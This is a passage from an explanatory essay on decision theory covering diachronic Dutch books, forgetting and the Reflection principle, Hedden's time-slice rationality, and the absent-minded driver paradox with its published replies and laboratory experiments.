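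That last point fits the result about agents without a record. If trades can come in any order, only a standing rule about what to accept in exchange for what can protect such an agent, and the rule has to fit a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell's contract is such a rule once the members have drawn the random numbers, and the committee can then forget every offer it has seen. A standing rule does not help the mother if she has to toss the coin first and act on it later, because which child should get the treat depends on how the coin fell.

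## Losing bets caused by forgetting what one knew

An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money because of its beliefs. The Dutch book against someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance exploits beliefs that are inconsistent at a single moment. Forgetting can cause losses even if the agent's beliefs are consistent at noon and again at night. If the noon beliefs differ from the night beliefs, a dealer who trades with the agent at both times can profit from the difference.

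### Conditionalization and Lewis's Dutch book

The standard rule for changing one's beliefs is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new degree of belief in any claim H should equal its old degree of belief in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

Someone who draws a card from a shuffled pack gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52. If they then learn that the card is a spade, they should raise this to (1/52) / (1/4), or 1/13.

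The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that update in any other way. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a version with numbers. An agent thinks E 50% likely, and thinks H 75% likely given E. But if it learns E, its belief in H will in fact be 65%. A bookmaker offers it three bets, and adds a cent each time he asks it to bet:

1. Before the agent learns whether E is true, it can take a bet that wins $25 if E and H are both true, loses $75 if E is true and H false, and is void if E is false.
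2. At the same time, it can take a bet that wins $5 if E is true and loses $5 if not.
3. If E turns out to be true, it can take a bet that loses $35 if H is true and wins $65 if not.

Each bet is fair by the agent's beliefs when the bookmaker offers it. Given E, the first has an expected value of 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0, and the third has an expected value of 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0. The agent accepts all three bets because the bookmaker adds a little money to each. In effect, it has bought a $100 bet on H for $75 and sold it for $65, so bets 1 and 3 together lose $10 whenever E is true. Bet 2 wins $5 if E is true and loses $5 if E is false, so the agent loses $5 either way, less a cent or two.

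*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general formula, in which the loss is the probability of E times the gap between the two beliefs in H times the stake. Here the loss is 0.5 × 0.10 × $100 = $5. The argument assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of a known list of mutually exclusive things and cannot be mistaken about which one it has learned.

### How much a bookmaker can take

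Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out the most that a book of this kind can extract. They compare the agent's current prediction of some quantity with the average of the predictions it will make after its next update, weighted by how likely it now thinks each possible observation. For an agent that conditionalizes, the two always agree. For other agents, let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any one event. The largest share of its wealth that the agent can lose for certain is then

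D / (1 + D).

In Hedden's example, if the agent would update correctly on learning that E is false, its future belief in H is on average 5 percentage points below its present belief. D is 0.05, and the bookmaker can take at most 4.8% of the agent's wealth.

The proof uses three trades. Suppose the agent's present price for a $1 ticket is higher than its average future price by D. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket at the present price. He also pays it the average future price in exchange for a promise to pay him its new price after the update. After the update, he buys a matching ticket from the agent at the new price. This payment cancels the one the agent promised, and the two tickets cancel each other, so the agent has lost D per ticket. The divisor 1 + D arises because the agent must always hold enough to pay the most it could owe on contracts it has sold. If it starts with $1 and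 the bookmaker trades n tickets, it is left with 1 − nD and must be able to pay n, so n can be at most 1/(1 + D). Reason and colleagues also prove that no other set of trades at the agent's prices does better.

This is an upper limit on what someone could win from the agent by knowing how it updates and trading with it both before and after the update, not a forecast of what the agent will lose. Reason and colleagues also ran experiments in which models chose what data to collect next. Incoherence often changed the choice, but how much harm the change did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

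### Certain at noon, unsure at night

The proof doesn't require the update to involve learning, so it also covers forgetting. Suppose that at noon an agent is certain of some claim X and pays $0.95 for a ticket that is worth $1 if X is true. By night it has forgotten this and thinks X is 50% likely, so it sells the ticket for $0.55. The agent expected to gain $0.05 from each trade, but it ends up $0.40 poorer whether or not X is true. The dealer had to know that the agent would forget, but didn't need an opinion about X.

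At the agent's own fair prices of $1 and $0.50, D is 0.5 and the ceiling is a third of its wealth. Reason and colleagues do not count a ticket the agent holds as cover for one it sells, so the agent needs $1 in reserve at night and must start with at least $1.40. Its $0.40 loss is then at most 29% of its wealth. An agent that started with only $0.95 would lose 42%, but it could not cover its bets under their accounting, so the ceiling does not apply to it.

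The forgetting has to be thorough, because an agent that finds the ticket in the evening and remembers paying $0.95 for it can infer that it once had good evidence for X, and its credence in X will no longer be 50%. A dealer can get around this by leaving the old ticket alone and asking the agent for a new promise to pay $1 if X is true, in exchange for $0.55 now.

Suppose the agent foresees all this at noon. If the dealer will only buy back the noon ticket, the agent can refuse to buy it. It then loses nothing, though it gives up the five cents it would have made by buying and keeping the ticket. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that Dutch books spread over time are harmless because agents will foresee them and decline the opening bets. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms answered them convincingly in 1993.

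Looking ahead helps the agent much less if the dealer will ask to buy a new ticket at night whatever happens at noon. Because the agent is certain of X, it expects to lose $0.45 on the night sale and gain $0.05 by buying the noon ticket. It therefore buys the noon ticket, knowing it will end up $0.40 down, because refusing would leave it $0.45 down.

The agent does better if it can preserve information through the memory loss. With a note that it will trust at night, it makes five cents instead of losing forty, so the note is worth up to $0.45. A standing instruction never to write tickets would also work if it survived the memory loss, though the agent would miss some good sales. But the agent has no reason to lower its noon belief in X to 50%, since it has learned nothing that counts against X.

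### The forgotten dinner and the road to Shangri-La

Reflection, a well-known principle proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984, nevertheless appears to require that. Under Reflection, an agent should defer to the beliefs it expects to have later. Its present degree of belief in H, given that its later degree of belief in H will be r, should be r. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book built in the same way as Lewis's. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes the dispute that followed, in which some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude something must be wrong with all Dutch books spread over time, including the one for conditionalization.

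Some of the clearest cases against Reflection involve forgetting. Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, imagines someone eating spaghetti for dinner who knows that they will later forget the meal. They will remember only that they eat spaghetti at about 10% of dinners, so their later degree of belief that they had it tonight will be 10%. Reflection requires them to have the same degree of belief now, while they are eating it. Yet if they are certain that they are eating spaghetti, D is 0.9, and a bookmaker who trades with them during dinner and again after they forget can take up to 47% of their wealth.

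Frank Arntzenius published a case in 2003 in which someone may lose a belief without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. A traveller who takes the mountain road keeps their memories of it, but if they go by sea, on arrival the monks replace their memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose the coin sends the traveller by the mountains. On the road, they are certain of the route. On arrival, their memories are genuine and intact, but they would have the same ones if they had come by sea, so their confidence that they came by the mountains should fall to 50%. Hedden points out that conditionalization would keep them certain, since they have learned nothing new that bears on the question.

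A different belief on arrival would only move the traveller's loss from one route to the other. Let c be the probability they assign, once there, to having come by the mountains. It has to be the same after either journey, because they can't tell the journeys apart. Suppose that while they are travelling, a dealer sells them a ticket that pays $1 if they are on the route it names, and that it names the correct one. On arrival he buys a matching ticket from them. Both sales are at prices the traveller considers fair, and they cannot work out the route from his offers. He makes 1 − c dollars if they came by the mountains and c dollars if they came by sea, so his average profit over the two routes is 50 cents whatever c is. To avoid the loss, the traveller needs a reliable record of the route or has to stop trading.

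The dealer also has to trade with the traveller on the road. Before the toss, the traveller gives the mountain route a probability of 50% and expects to give it 50% on arrival, so D is zero for a dealer who trades with them only at those two times. The same holds for the diner, who would have given spaghetti 10% before dinner and will give it 10% again afterwards. Someone who learns something and then forgets it completely can be exploited in this way only by people who trade with them while they know it.

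### One person at two times, or two people

In 1991 David Christensen argued that a loss of this kind reveals no fault. If one person is certain of X and another thinks it 50% likely, a dealer can buy a ticket from the doubter for $0.55 and sell one to the believer for $0.95. Together the two lose $0.40, but nobody would call either of them irrational, because people may disagree. Christensen thought that beliefs held at different times are like beliefs held by different people, and need not cohere.

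A single language model can be open to a similar guaranteed loss. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measured how much the probability a model gives a claim changes with the format of the question, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within one format the probabilities were close to coherent, but across formats a trader could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy attributes part of this inconsistency to training on text by authors who disagree, since a model that predicts each author well will also reproduce the disagreement.

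Hedden turns Christensen's comparison into a general theory, which he calls time-slice rationality. What an agent ought to believe at a time depends only on its state of mind at that time, and its beliefs about its own earlier or later opinions have the same status as its beliefs about other people's. He argues for this partly with a case of copying, in which a machine scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Conditionalization says how a person's new beliefs should relate to that same person's old ones, so to apply it to the Los Angeles duplicate we must first decide whether she is the woman from New York. Hedden thinks that question is irrelevant, because what she ought to believe depends on the evidence she has now.

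Hedden treats a Dutch book spread over time as a Prisoner's Dilemma between an earlier and a later self. The noon and night trades fit this description exactly, as long as the dealer asks for a new ticket at night. The table gives the agent's expected result, first by its noon beliefs and then by its night beliefs.

| | Sells at night | Refuses at night |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at noon | −$0.40 by noon beliefs, −$0.40 by night beliefs | +$0.05 by noon beliefs, −$0.45 by night beliefs |
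| Refuses at noon | −$0.45 by noon beliefs, +$0.05 by night beliefs | $0 by both |

At noon, buying is better by five cents whatever happens at night, and at night, selling is better by five cents whatever happened at noon. Yet by both sets of beliefs, refusing both times is better than accepting both times. Hedden argues that the loss doesn't come from a lack of concern, because the earlier and later selves want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. This is his answer to the objection that prisoners don't care about each other, while people usually care about their future selves.

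In place of conditionalization, he proposes that an agent's beliefs at any time should be the uniquely rational starting probabilities conditioned on all the evidence the agent has at that time. This gives the same results as ordinary conditionalization if the agent only gains evidence, but if the agent forgets, its beliefs return to whatever the remaining evidence supports. An agent that follows the rule can be certain of X at noon and only 50% confident of it at night, and it will lose the $0.40 without having made a mistake.

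The proposal requires that any body of evidence support exactly one state of belief. Many philosophers deny this, but without it the rule would let someone with perfect memory change their mind every hour. Bradley (2021) also treats memory loss through constraints that hold at a single time, and extends the approach to agents that doubt their own reasoning. But *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising replacements for conditionalization fail, and sketches another.

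Michael Titelbaum's *Quitting Certainties* (2013) keeps a rule that connects beliefs at different times but still allows for forgetting. Roughly, the rule requires the agent's beliefs at any two times to agree once each set is made conditional on whatever the agent was certain of only at the other time. If the agent thought X 50% likely in the morning, became certain at noon, and by night has lost exactly what it learned, its belief should go back to 50%. A fall to 20% would break the rule. But an agent that goes back to 50% still loses the $0.40, so even a theory with requirements across time need not treat the loss as a sign of irrationality.

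### The reply on behalf of the Dutch book

Briggs thinks Christensen's comparison goes too far. People use their beliefs to draw inferences and make plans, and both take time. Someone could do neither if their later opinions fitted their earlier ones no better than a stranger's opinions did. A requirement of coherence over time should let people change their minds, but not in ways that make no sense from their present point of view. Briggs holds that conditionalization demands about the right amount of coherence.

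Briggs handles the spaghetti case by separating incoherence from self-doubt. The test holds fixed the bets an agent accepts and checks how they would pay in every possible world, including worlds where the agent believes something else. If the bets lose in every world, the beliefs behind them are incoherent. Lewis's bets lose in every world, as long as the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence. Van Fraassen's bets include one on the agent's own later opinion, and they make money in some worlds where that opinion turns out differently. They therefore show only that the agent suspects it will become incoherent, and that suspicion may be reasonable. So Briggs restricts Reflection to agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. The diner expects to forget, so the restricted principle doesn't apply, and they may keep believing they ate spaghetti.

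By this test, the agent that expects at noon to forget X has done nothing wrong, but if it does forget, its noon and night beliefs are incoherent taken together. Buying at $0.95 and selling at $0.55 loses $0.40 in every world, and neither trade is a bet on what the agent believes. Briggs accepts that incoherence is sometimes unavoidable or even worth choosing, and sees nothing wrong with self-doubt in those cases.

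The sequence of beliefs can fairly be called incoherent, but this is a weak criticism of the agent. At night, only certainty about X would remove the gap, and the agent no longer has any grounds for that certainty. In Shangri-La, no belief would remove the gap for both routes. The argument does give a forgetful agent a reason to want better memory. In the example, the note is worth up to $0.45 to the agent, but it is worth nothing if no one will trade with the agent both before and after it forgets.

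It is much more plausible to call the agent in Lewis's Dutch book irrational. That agent remembers everything, learns E, and moves to 65% when its own earlier judgment called for 75%. Hedden would fault it too, though not because it loses money. It has gained evidence and lost none, so his rule and conditionalization agree about what it should now believe. A forgetful agent can also make a simpler mistake. If it knows at noon that it will forget, and could write the note for a cent but doesn't, it has made a bad decision by its noon beliefs and preferences. That decision is irrational under ordinary expected utility theory, without any Dutch book.

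## The absent-minded driver, whose best plan looks wrong on the road

So far the forgetful agent has lost money to a dealer who traded with it before and after it forgot. It can also lose expected utility without a dealer, because the plan with the highest expected utility at the start may no longer look best when the agent has to act.

The standard example comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Someone sits in a bar late at night and plans the drive home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to the driver, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both exits ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver knows that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed another. This is absentmindedness in the strict sense,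 since a single journey can pass through the same information set twice.

### The plan made in the bar

A plan that involves no chance must treat both exits the same way, so it can't get the driver home. Always exiting leads to the dangerous area and yields 0, while always continuing leads to the motel and yields 1.

The driver can do better by randomizing. Suppose that they continue with probability p at every exit, with a fresh random draw each time. They then take the first exit with probability 1 − p, get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

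0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, where the slope of this formula, 4 − 6p, is zero. This gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 1 for the best plan that doesn't use chance.

### The same calculation at an exit

The driver adopts this plan, sets off and comes to an exit. If they made the trip many times, they would see the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of all the exits they saw would be first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore have the driver believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first exit. (They also consider a rival rule that gives 2/3, which doesn't restore the original plan either.)

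Now the driver works out again which p to use from here on. If this is the first exit, the rest of the journey is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, the rest is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Writing α for the probability that it is the first, the driver wants to maximize

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that number is negative. With α = 3/5, it is 1/3. A driver who decided in the bar to continue with probability 2/3 now prefers 1/3, and expects the change to raise the average payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits gets only 1 on average, the same as a driver who always continues to the motel.

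The new plan isn't stable either, because the belief of 3/5 came from the old one. Under the new plan, the driver would reach the second exit on only one trip in three, so α rises to 3/4 and the calculation now gives p = 1/2. In general, a driver who starts with p and recomputes gets 2/3 − p/2. The successive answers are 2/3, 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and so on, converging to 4/9. A driver who already continues with probability 4/9 gets the same answer after recomputing. The only time-consistent plan is therefore to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19.

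Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the driver has none of the usual reasons for changing their mind. Strotz's planner means to wait for the $110 but then takes the $100 because their preferences change. Other people change their plans because they learn something. The driver wants the same things throughout, has learned nothing new about the road, and already knew in the bar that they would reach an exit. Two plausible principles therefore conflict. One is to keep to the best plan unless one's preferences or information have changed. The other is to maximize expected utility at every decision point, given one's beliefs at that point.

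This is awkward for coherence arguments, because a driver who maximizes expected utility at every exit, and so settles on the plan that survives recomputation, gives up 4/27, a ninth of the best plan's value.

### Why the driver needs a new random draw each time

An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a random choice between two acts to each of the acts, because the expected utility of the random choice is an average of theirs and can't exceed the larger one. But the driver strictly prefers continuing with probability 2/3 both to always exiting and to always continuing.

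The driver's preferences between destinations, and between lotteries over destinations, still satisfy all four axioms. The driver would get a true mixture of "always exit" and "always continue" by tossing one coin in the bar and obeying it at both exits. This mixture leads to the dangerous area with probability 1 − p and to the motel with probability p, so it is worth p, which is at most 1. Separate draws at each exit produce a different lottery, which shifts a probability of p(1 − p) from the motel to home. Home is worth 3 more than the motel, so the value rises from p to p + 3p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

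So the draws at the two exits have to be independent. A driver who tosses a coin once and writes the result on their hand does no better than one who always continues, and neither does a program whose random-number generator starts from the same seed at both exits. With a device that counted the exits, the driver could continue at the first, turn off at the second and get the full payoff of 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids.

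The driver has a utility function that ranks destinations, and has to apply it to the whole journey. An observer who watched the driver at a single exit might wrongly conclude that the driver violates independence, because no pair of utilities for "exit" and "continue" makes a random choice between them better than both.

John Isbell, who treated the single forgetful player as an organization of many agents, proved in 1957 that if a decision tree has no absentmindedness, then for every plan that uses chance, some plan without chance does at least as well. In such a tree, any path passes through each information set at most once. With the agent's behaviour elsewhere held fixed, its expected utility is therefore an average of what each action at that set would yield, weighted by the probability of taking that action. The agent does at least as well by always taking the best action there, and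 it can make this change at each information set in turn.

For the agent that forgets which drawer holds the key, expected utility is linear in each of its two probabilities when the other is fixed, so randomizing can't improve on using the same drawer both times. The driver's expected utility, however, contains a p² term because the same probability applies twice on one journey.

The converse also holds. For any tree with absentmindedness, some utilities make randomizing strictly better. One way is to assign utility 1 to the outcome of a path that passes through the same information set twice and takes different actions there, and 0 to every other outcome. No fixed plan can follow this path, but a plan that gives every action a positive probability sometimes will. So absentmindedness is the only kind of forgetting that can make randomizing strictly better. The phones that had to choose their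 content at random are in the driver's position, because one run of the system passes through many phones that have no information distinguishing one from another.

Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is sharpest when the driver has no random device. The best plan is then to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing only 1. But a driver who exits here would have exited at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit, and turning off leads to the dangerous area. The driver should therefore continue, but then the two exits are equally likely again and exiting looks better.

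### Best plans that the agent wants to change

For an agent with perfect recall, a plan is ex ante optimal exactly when it is time consistent. Such an agent can reach an information set by only one series of its own observations and actions, so its choices from there on affect only that part of the tree. Any change that improves its prospects at that point would therefore have improved the whole plan. This equivalence fails for the driver, who has only one optimal plan and only one time-consistent plan, and the two are different.

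The rule can also fail without absentmindedness. Halpern and Pass (2022) discuss another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. It can stop and collect 2, or go on. If it goes on, it forgets what it saw and has to guess which way chance moved. A correct guess is worth 3 if chance moved left and 4 if it moved right. Guessing "right" when chance moved left is worth −6, and guessing "left" when chance moved right is worth −2.

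| Plan | Result after left | Result after right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop after left, go on after right and guess right | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Go on after left and guess left, stop after right | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always go on and guess left | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always go on and guess right | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The best plan is to stop if chance moves left and go on if it moves right. But if chance moves left and the agent reconsiders its whole plan, it would rather go on and guess left, which gives it 3 instead of 2. If chance moves right, it wants to go on and guess right. No plan includes both guesses, so no plan is time consistent in this example.

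An agent that changed its plan after left and kept to it after right would average 3.5, more than any plan in the table. To do this, it would have to guess correctly each time, but by hypothesis it can't tell the two cases apart when it guesses. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern identified the problem in 1997. If an agent can switch plans and always knows which plan it is following, it can infer something about what it saw from its current plan, so the information sets no longer describe what it knows.

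Whether forgetting causes this trouble depends on what the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in trees without absentmindedness, optimal and time-consistent plans coincide if, roughly, the agent forgets only its own past choices and remembers whatever it learned about chance events. With absentmindedness, the trouble can arise even when the best plan involves no randomizing. In one of their trees, the best plan is worth 1, but halfway through the agent thinks a different plan would be worth 1.5.

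### What the driver can change at an exit

The recalculation at the exit assumes that the driver can choose p for this exit and any later one. It also holds fixed the driver's belief about where they are, which depends on what they did earlier. Most published replies question the first assumption.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and that the driver knows the same reasoning applies at both exits. To test a plan, the driver should therefore assume they will follow it at the other exit and ask whether they have any reason to act differently at this one.

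The plan to continue with probability 2/3 passes this test. Exiting here is worth 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second, so its expected utility is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If the driver continues at the first exit, they will follow the plan at the second, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If they continue at the second exit, they get 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

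There is a reason for the match. Suppose the driver continues with probability q at the other exit. At the first exit, which they see on every trip, continuing instead of exiting gains them 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. At the second exit, which they see on a fraction q of trips, continuing loses them 3. The average effect per trip is 4 − 3q − 3q = 4 − 6q, which is the slope of 4q − 3q², the plan's value as judged in the bar. At the best plan the slope is zero, so a change at a single exit brings no gain on average.

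Piccione and Rubinstein had described this test themselves, calling it the modified multiself approach, and proved that an optimal plan always passes it. In other problems, inferior plans can pass it too. The driver must also assign the right probability, 3/5, to being at the first exit. If the driver assigned 2/3 instead, continuing would look better than exiting, and the driver would want to change the plan.

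Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same answer by replacing the driver with two agents that want the same thing. One is chosen at random to act at the first exit, and the other acts at the second if the first continues. Neither agent acts twice, so there is no absentmindedness. Gilboa thinks we can and should formulate every decision problem this way. An equilibrium here is a pair of rules from which neither agent gains by departing alone. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3.

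The two agents also have an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 if the one that exits comes first and 4 if it comes second. Each order is equally likely, so their average payoff is 2. A lone driver can't use this arrangement, having no way to tell which role to play. Two copies of a program could use it if each had a different serial number to act on.

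Gilboa's version also helps with a puzzle about the value of the journey. The best plan is worth 4/3 to the driver in the bar, but 1.6 at an exit. Halpern and Adam Grove observed that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the journey while still in the bar, but would refuse it at an exit, despite having been certain to reach one. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, thinks the two-agent version resolves this very clearly. The arithmetic supports this. Each agent acts with probability 5/6, because it goes first half the time, and when it is due to go second, the other agent continues two times out of three. If an agent never acts, the other has taken the first exit and the payoff is 0. Having to act rules out that outcome, which raises the expected payoff from 4/3 to (4/3) ÷ (5/6) = 1.6.

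A lone driver gets no such news, because they see an exit on every trip. They rate the journey more highly because trips that pass two exits count twice in their beliefs. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger whose valuation of a lottery ticket changes similarly between the start of a trip and an intersection. As with the driver, the decision that is best at the start is still best at the intersection.

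Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, lets the agent change a little more. It can revise its present action and anything it planned for situations that the original plan would never have led to, because there it will notice that something has changed. Everywhere else it will assume that it has kept to its plan. In the guessing example, if the agent goes on after left, it soon forgets what it saw but remembers that it meant to go on only after right. It infers that chance moved right, guesses right and gets −6, so it has no good reason to go on. Battigalli finds this even more compelling for a team in which one member sees the move and another makes the guess.

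In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept this for teams that can't communicate, but they point out that an agent may be able to pass on an order when it can't pass on information. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the message "fire". Similarly, someone may forget a long report but remember what they decided after reading it. If the agent can pass an order to its later self, it can go on after left and tell itself to guess left. The decision tree alone doesn't show whether the agent can do this.

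Halpern's reply allows the driver to revise the whole plan, but only the first time they reach an exit. The problem and its solution are then the same as in the bar. One possible defense is that a driver who wants to change the plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver should also draw conclusions from not wanting to change the plan. A driver who reconsiders and decides to keep it may well be at the second exit.

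Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that the driver's evaluation of the plan changes on the road, but he argues in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) that this gives the driver no real reason to abandon the plan. As Milano and Perea summarize his reasoning in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2023), the plan covers both exits, and a driver who may already have passed the first can no longer be sure of being able to carry out all of it. The driver's position has changed since the bar, so it is not surprising that they value the plan differently.

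Lipman thinks Gilboa's reply and the reply by Aumann and colleagues make essentially the same argument. He also doubts that there is one correct way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. If the driver assumes that the rule they pick now will also apply at any later exit, exiting with probability 5/9 is again the only consistent rule.

### What Piccione and Rubinstein answered

In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein say they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox. They think a driver who can commit to the best plan should obviously do so, but they don't accept that a driver at one exit has to treat the choice at the other as beyond their control. Aumann and colleagues had suggested that a driver could control a later choice only by some "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask by what equally mysterious process the driver becomes convinced that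 changing their mind now is no evidence of what they will do when the same circumstances recur.

Milano and Perea make a similar objection. The agents at the two exits are the same person at different times, reasoning in the same way, so if one had chosen differently, the other probably would have too. The objection seems at least as strong for two copies of a program. It is much weaker for two employees who reason separately, and in their case the view that each controls only their own exit is correct.

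Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver does control the later choice. At each exit, the driver runs a program that computes the best plan and then prompts him to type Y or N. Typing Y carries out the plan, while typing N replaces the program with one that continues with a stated probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the program's plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. A driver who expects to have typed Y at any earlier exit values Y at 1.6 and N at 1.8, just as in the original recomputation. He therefore prefers N, even though it seems that a rational driver should always type Y, since the program has already computed the best plan.

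This version does give the driver control over the later exit, but it also changes the decision tree, and a driver who knew about the question in advance would include it in the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein do not carry out this calculation. If the driver types N with probability n whenever the question appears, the journey is worth

4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3

as judged in the bar. The best choice is n = 1/4, which makes the journey worth 1.375, more than the 4/3 the driver gets by always typing Y. Typing N occasionally helps because the installed program carries something over from one exit to the next. A driver who follows this plan finds Y and N equally good whenever the question appears, and so has no reason to depart from it. When the power to change a later choice is real and the plan takes it into account, the advice in the bar and the advice at the exit agree. This supports Aumann and colleagues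 as far as causes are concerned, but it doesn't settle whether the driver should treat their present choice as evidence about the other one.

### A state that depends on the act

Another way out, suggested by Piccione and Rubinstein, is to deny that the driver should maximize expected utility at an exit in the usual way. The standard formula assumes that the agent's degree of belief in a state does not depend on the act. Leonard Savage, who gave the standard account of expected utility with subjective probabilities, required this independence. "This is the second exit" does not meet the requirement, because the driver reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first, under the same rule they are now choosing. Savage's axioms therefore do not support the recomputation, and a driver who refuses to act on it does not violate them.

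Milano and Perea try to restore the independence by redescribing the problem. They suppose that the driver may fail to notice an exit, in which case they drive past it and forget it. The driver may be inattentive at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only or at both, and planning to continue or to leave has no effect on which of these is true. Someone who plans to leave gets home only if they miss the first exit and notice the second, and they end up at the motel if they miss both. Leaving is therefore the better plan if

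4 × P(misses only the first) + P(misses both) > 1.

When the driver sees an exit, they learn that they haven't missed both. This rules out a case in which the two plans have the same result, so it can't change which plan is better. The driver's judgments in the bar and on the road therefore agree. But this story differs from the original, in which the driver notices every exit and can't tell which one it is.

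Milano and Perea also keep the original story and let the belief about location vary with the choice. A driver who considers a higher probability p of continuing should also think it more likely that they have already continued once. On this approach, the best p at an exit is about 0.53, and the plan is worth about 1.28 as judged in the bar. The best p is still not 2/3, because the driver is maximizing an average over exits instead of over journeys. The recomputed value of a plan is 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the average number of exits per trip. Lowering p slightly from 2/3 makes the average journey worse but leaves fewer exits to average over. Milano and Perea accept that the best plan on the road differs from the best plan in the bar, but deny that this is inconsistent, since in their view a driver who sees an exit learns that they have not already turned off toward the dangerous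 area.

### The driver in the laboratory

Several experimenters have put people in the driver's position. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller paired participants so that each pair made up one driver, much as in Gilboa's version. After repeated play, the partners learned to coordinate, one exiting and the other continuing. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, made individuals absentminded by showing them more road maps than they could remember. Their participants planned by choosing one action for both exits, which is like tossing a single coin in the bar, but on the road they could choose differently each time. Since the best plans differ in the two cases, a change of behaviour would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

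Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, removed this difference by having their 144 participants, students in Jena, use the same random device for planning and acting. For each map, a participant decided how many of the 100 balls in an imaginary urn to label "exit" and how many "continue". In the planning stage, the computer used one urn for both exits and put each ball back after drawing it, so the draws were independent. In the action stage, every map appeared twice over 144 rounds, and the participant filled an urn each time. The maps came in four background colours to make them harder to remember.

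Half of the participants saw each map's first exit before its second, so they were absentminded only if they failed to recognize the map. For the other half, the computer assigned the two urns to the exits at random, so even a participant with a perfect memory could not have known which exit they were choosing for. In each half, some participants also had to bet on which exit they were at.

Participants continued less often in the action stage than they had planned to, with all ten sets of payoffs that produce the paradox and in all four versions of the experiment. On average, the probability they gave to continuing was 69% of the planned level when they had to rely on memory, and 85% when the computer assigned the exits at random. Of the 40 differences, 37 were significant at the 10% level and 35 at the 5% level.

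One set of payoffs was the original driver's multiplied by ten. With these payoffs, a participant who planned to continue with probability 67% would lower it to 33% after recomputing once. Participants who relied on memory planned to continue with probability 77% or 78%, then lowered it to 53% without guessing and 44% with guessing. When the computer assigned the exits at random, the probabilities fell only from 80% to 76% and from 74% to 69%, and the drop from 80% to 76% was not significant.

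The random version is the cleaner test because participants who relied on memory had information that the driver in the story doesn't have. They rarely recognized individual maps, but they knew that early rounds mostly showed first exits, and they sensibly continued less often as the rounds went on.

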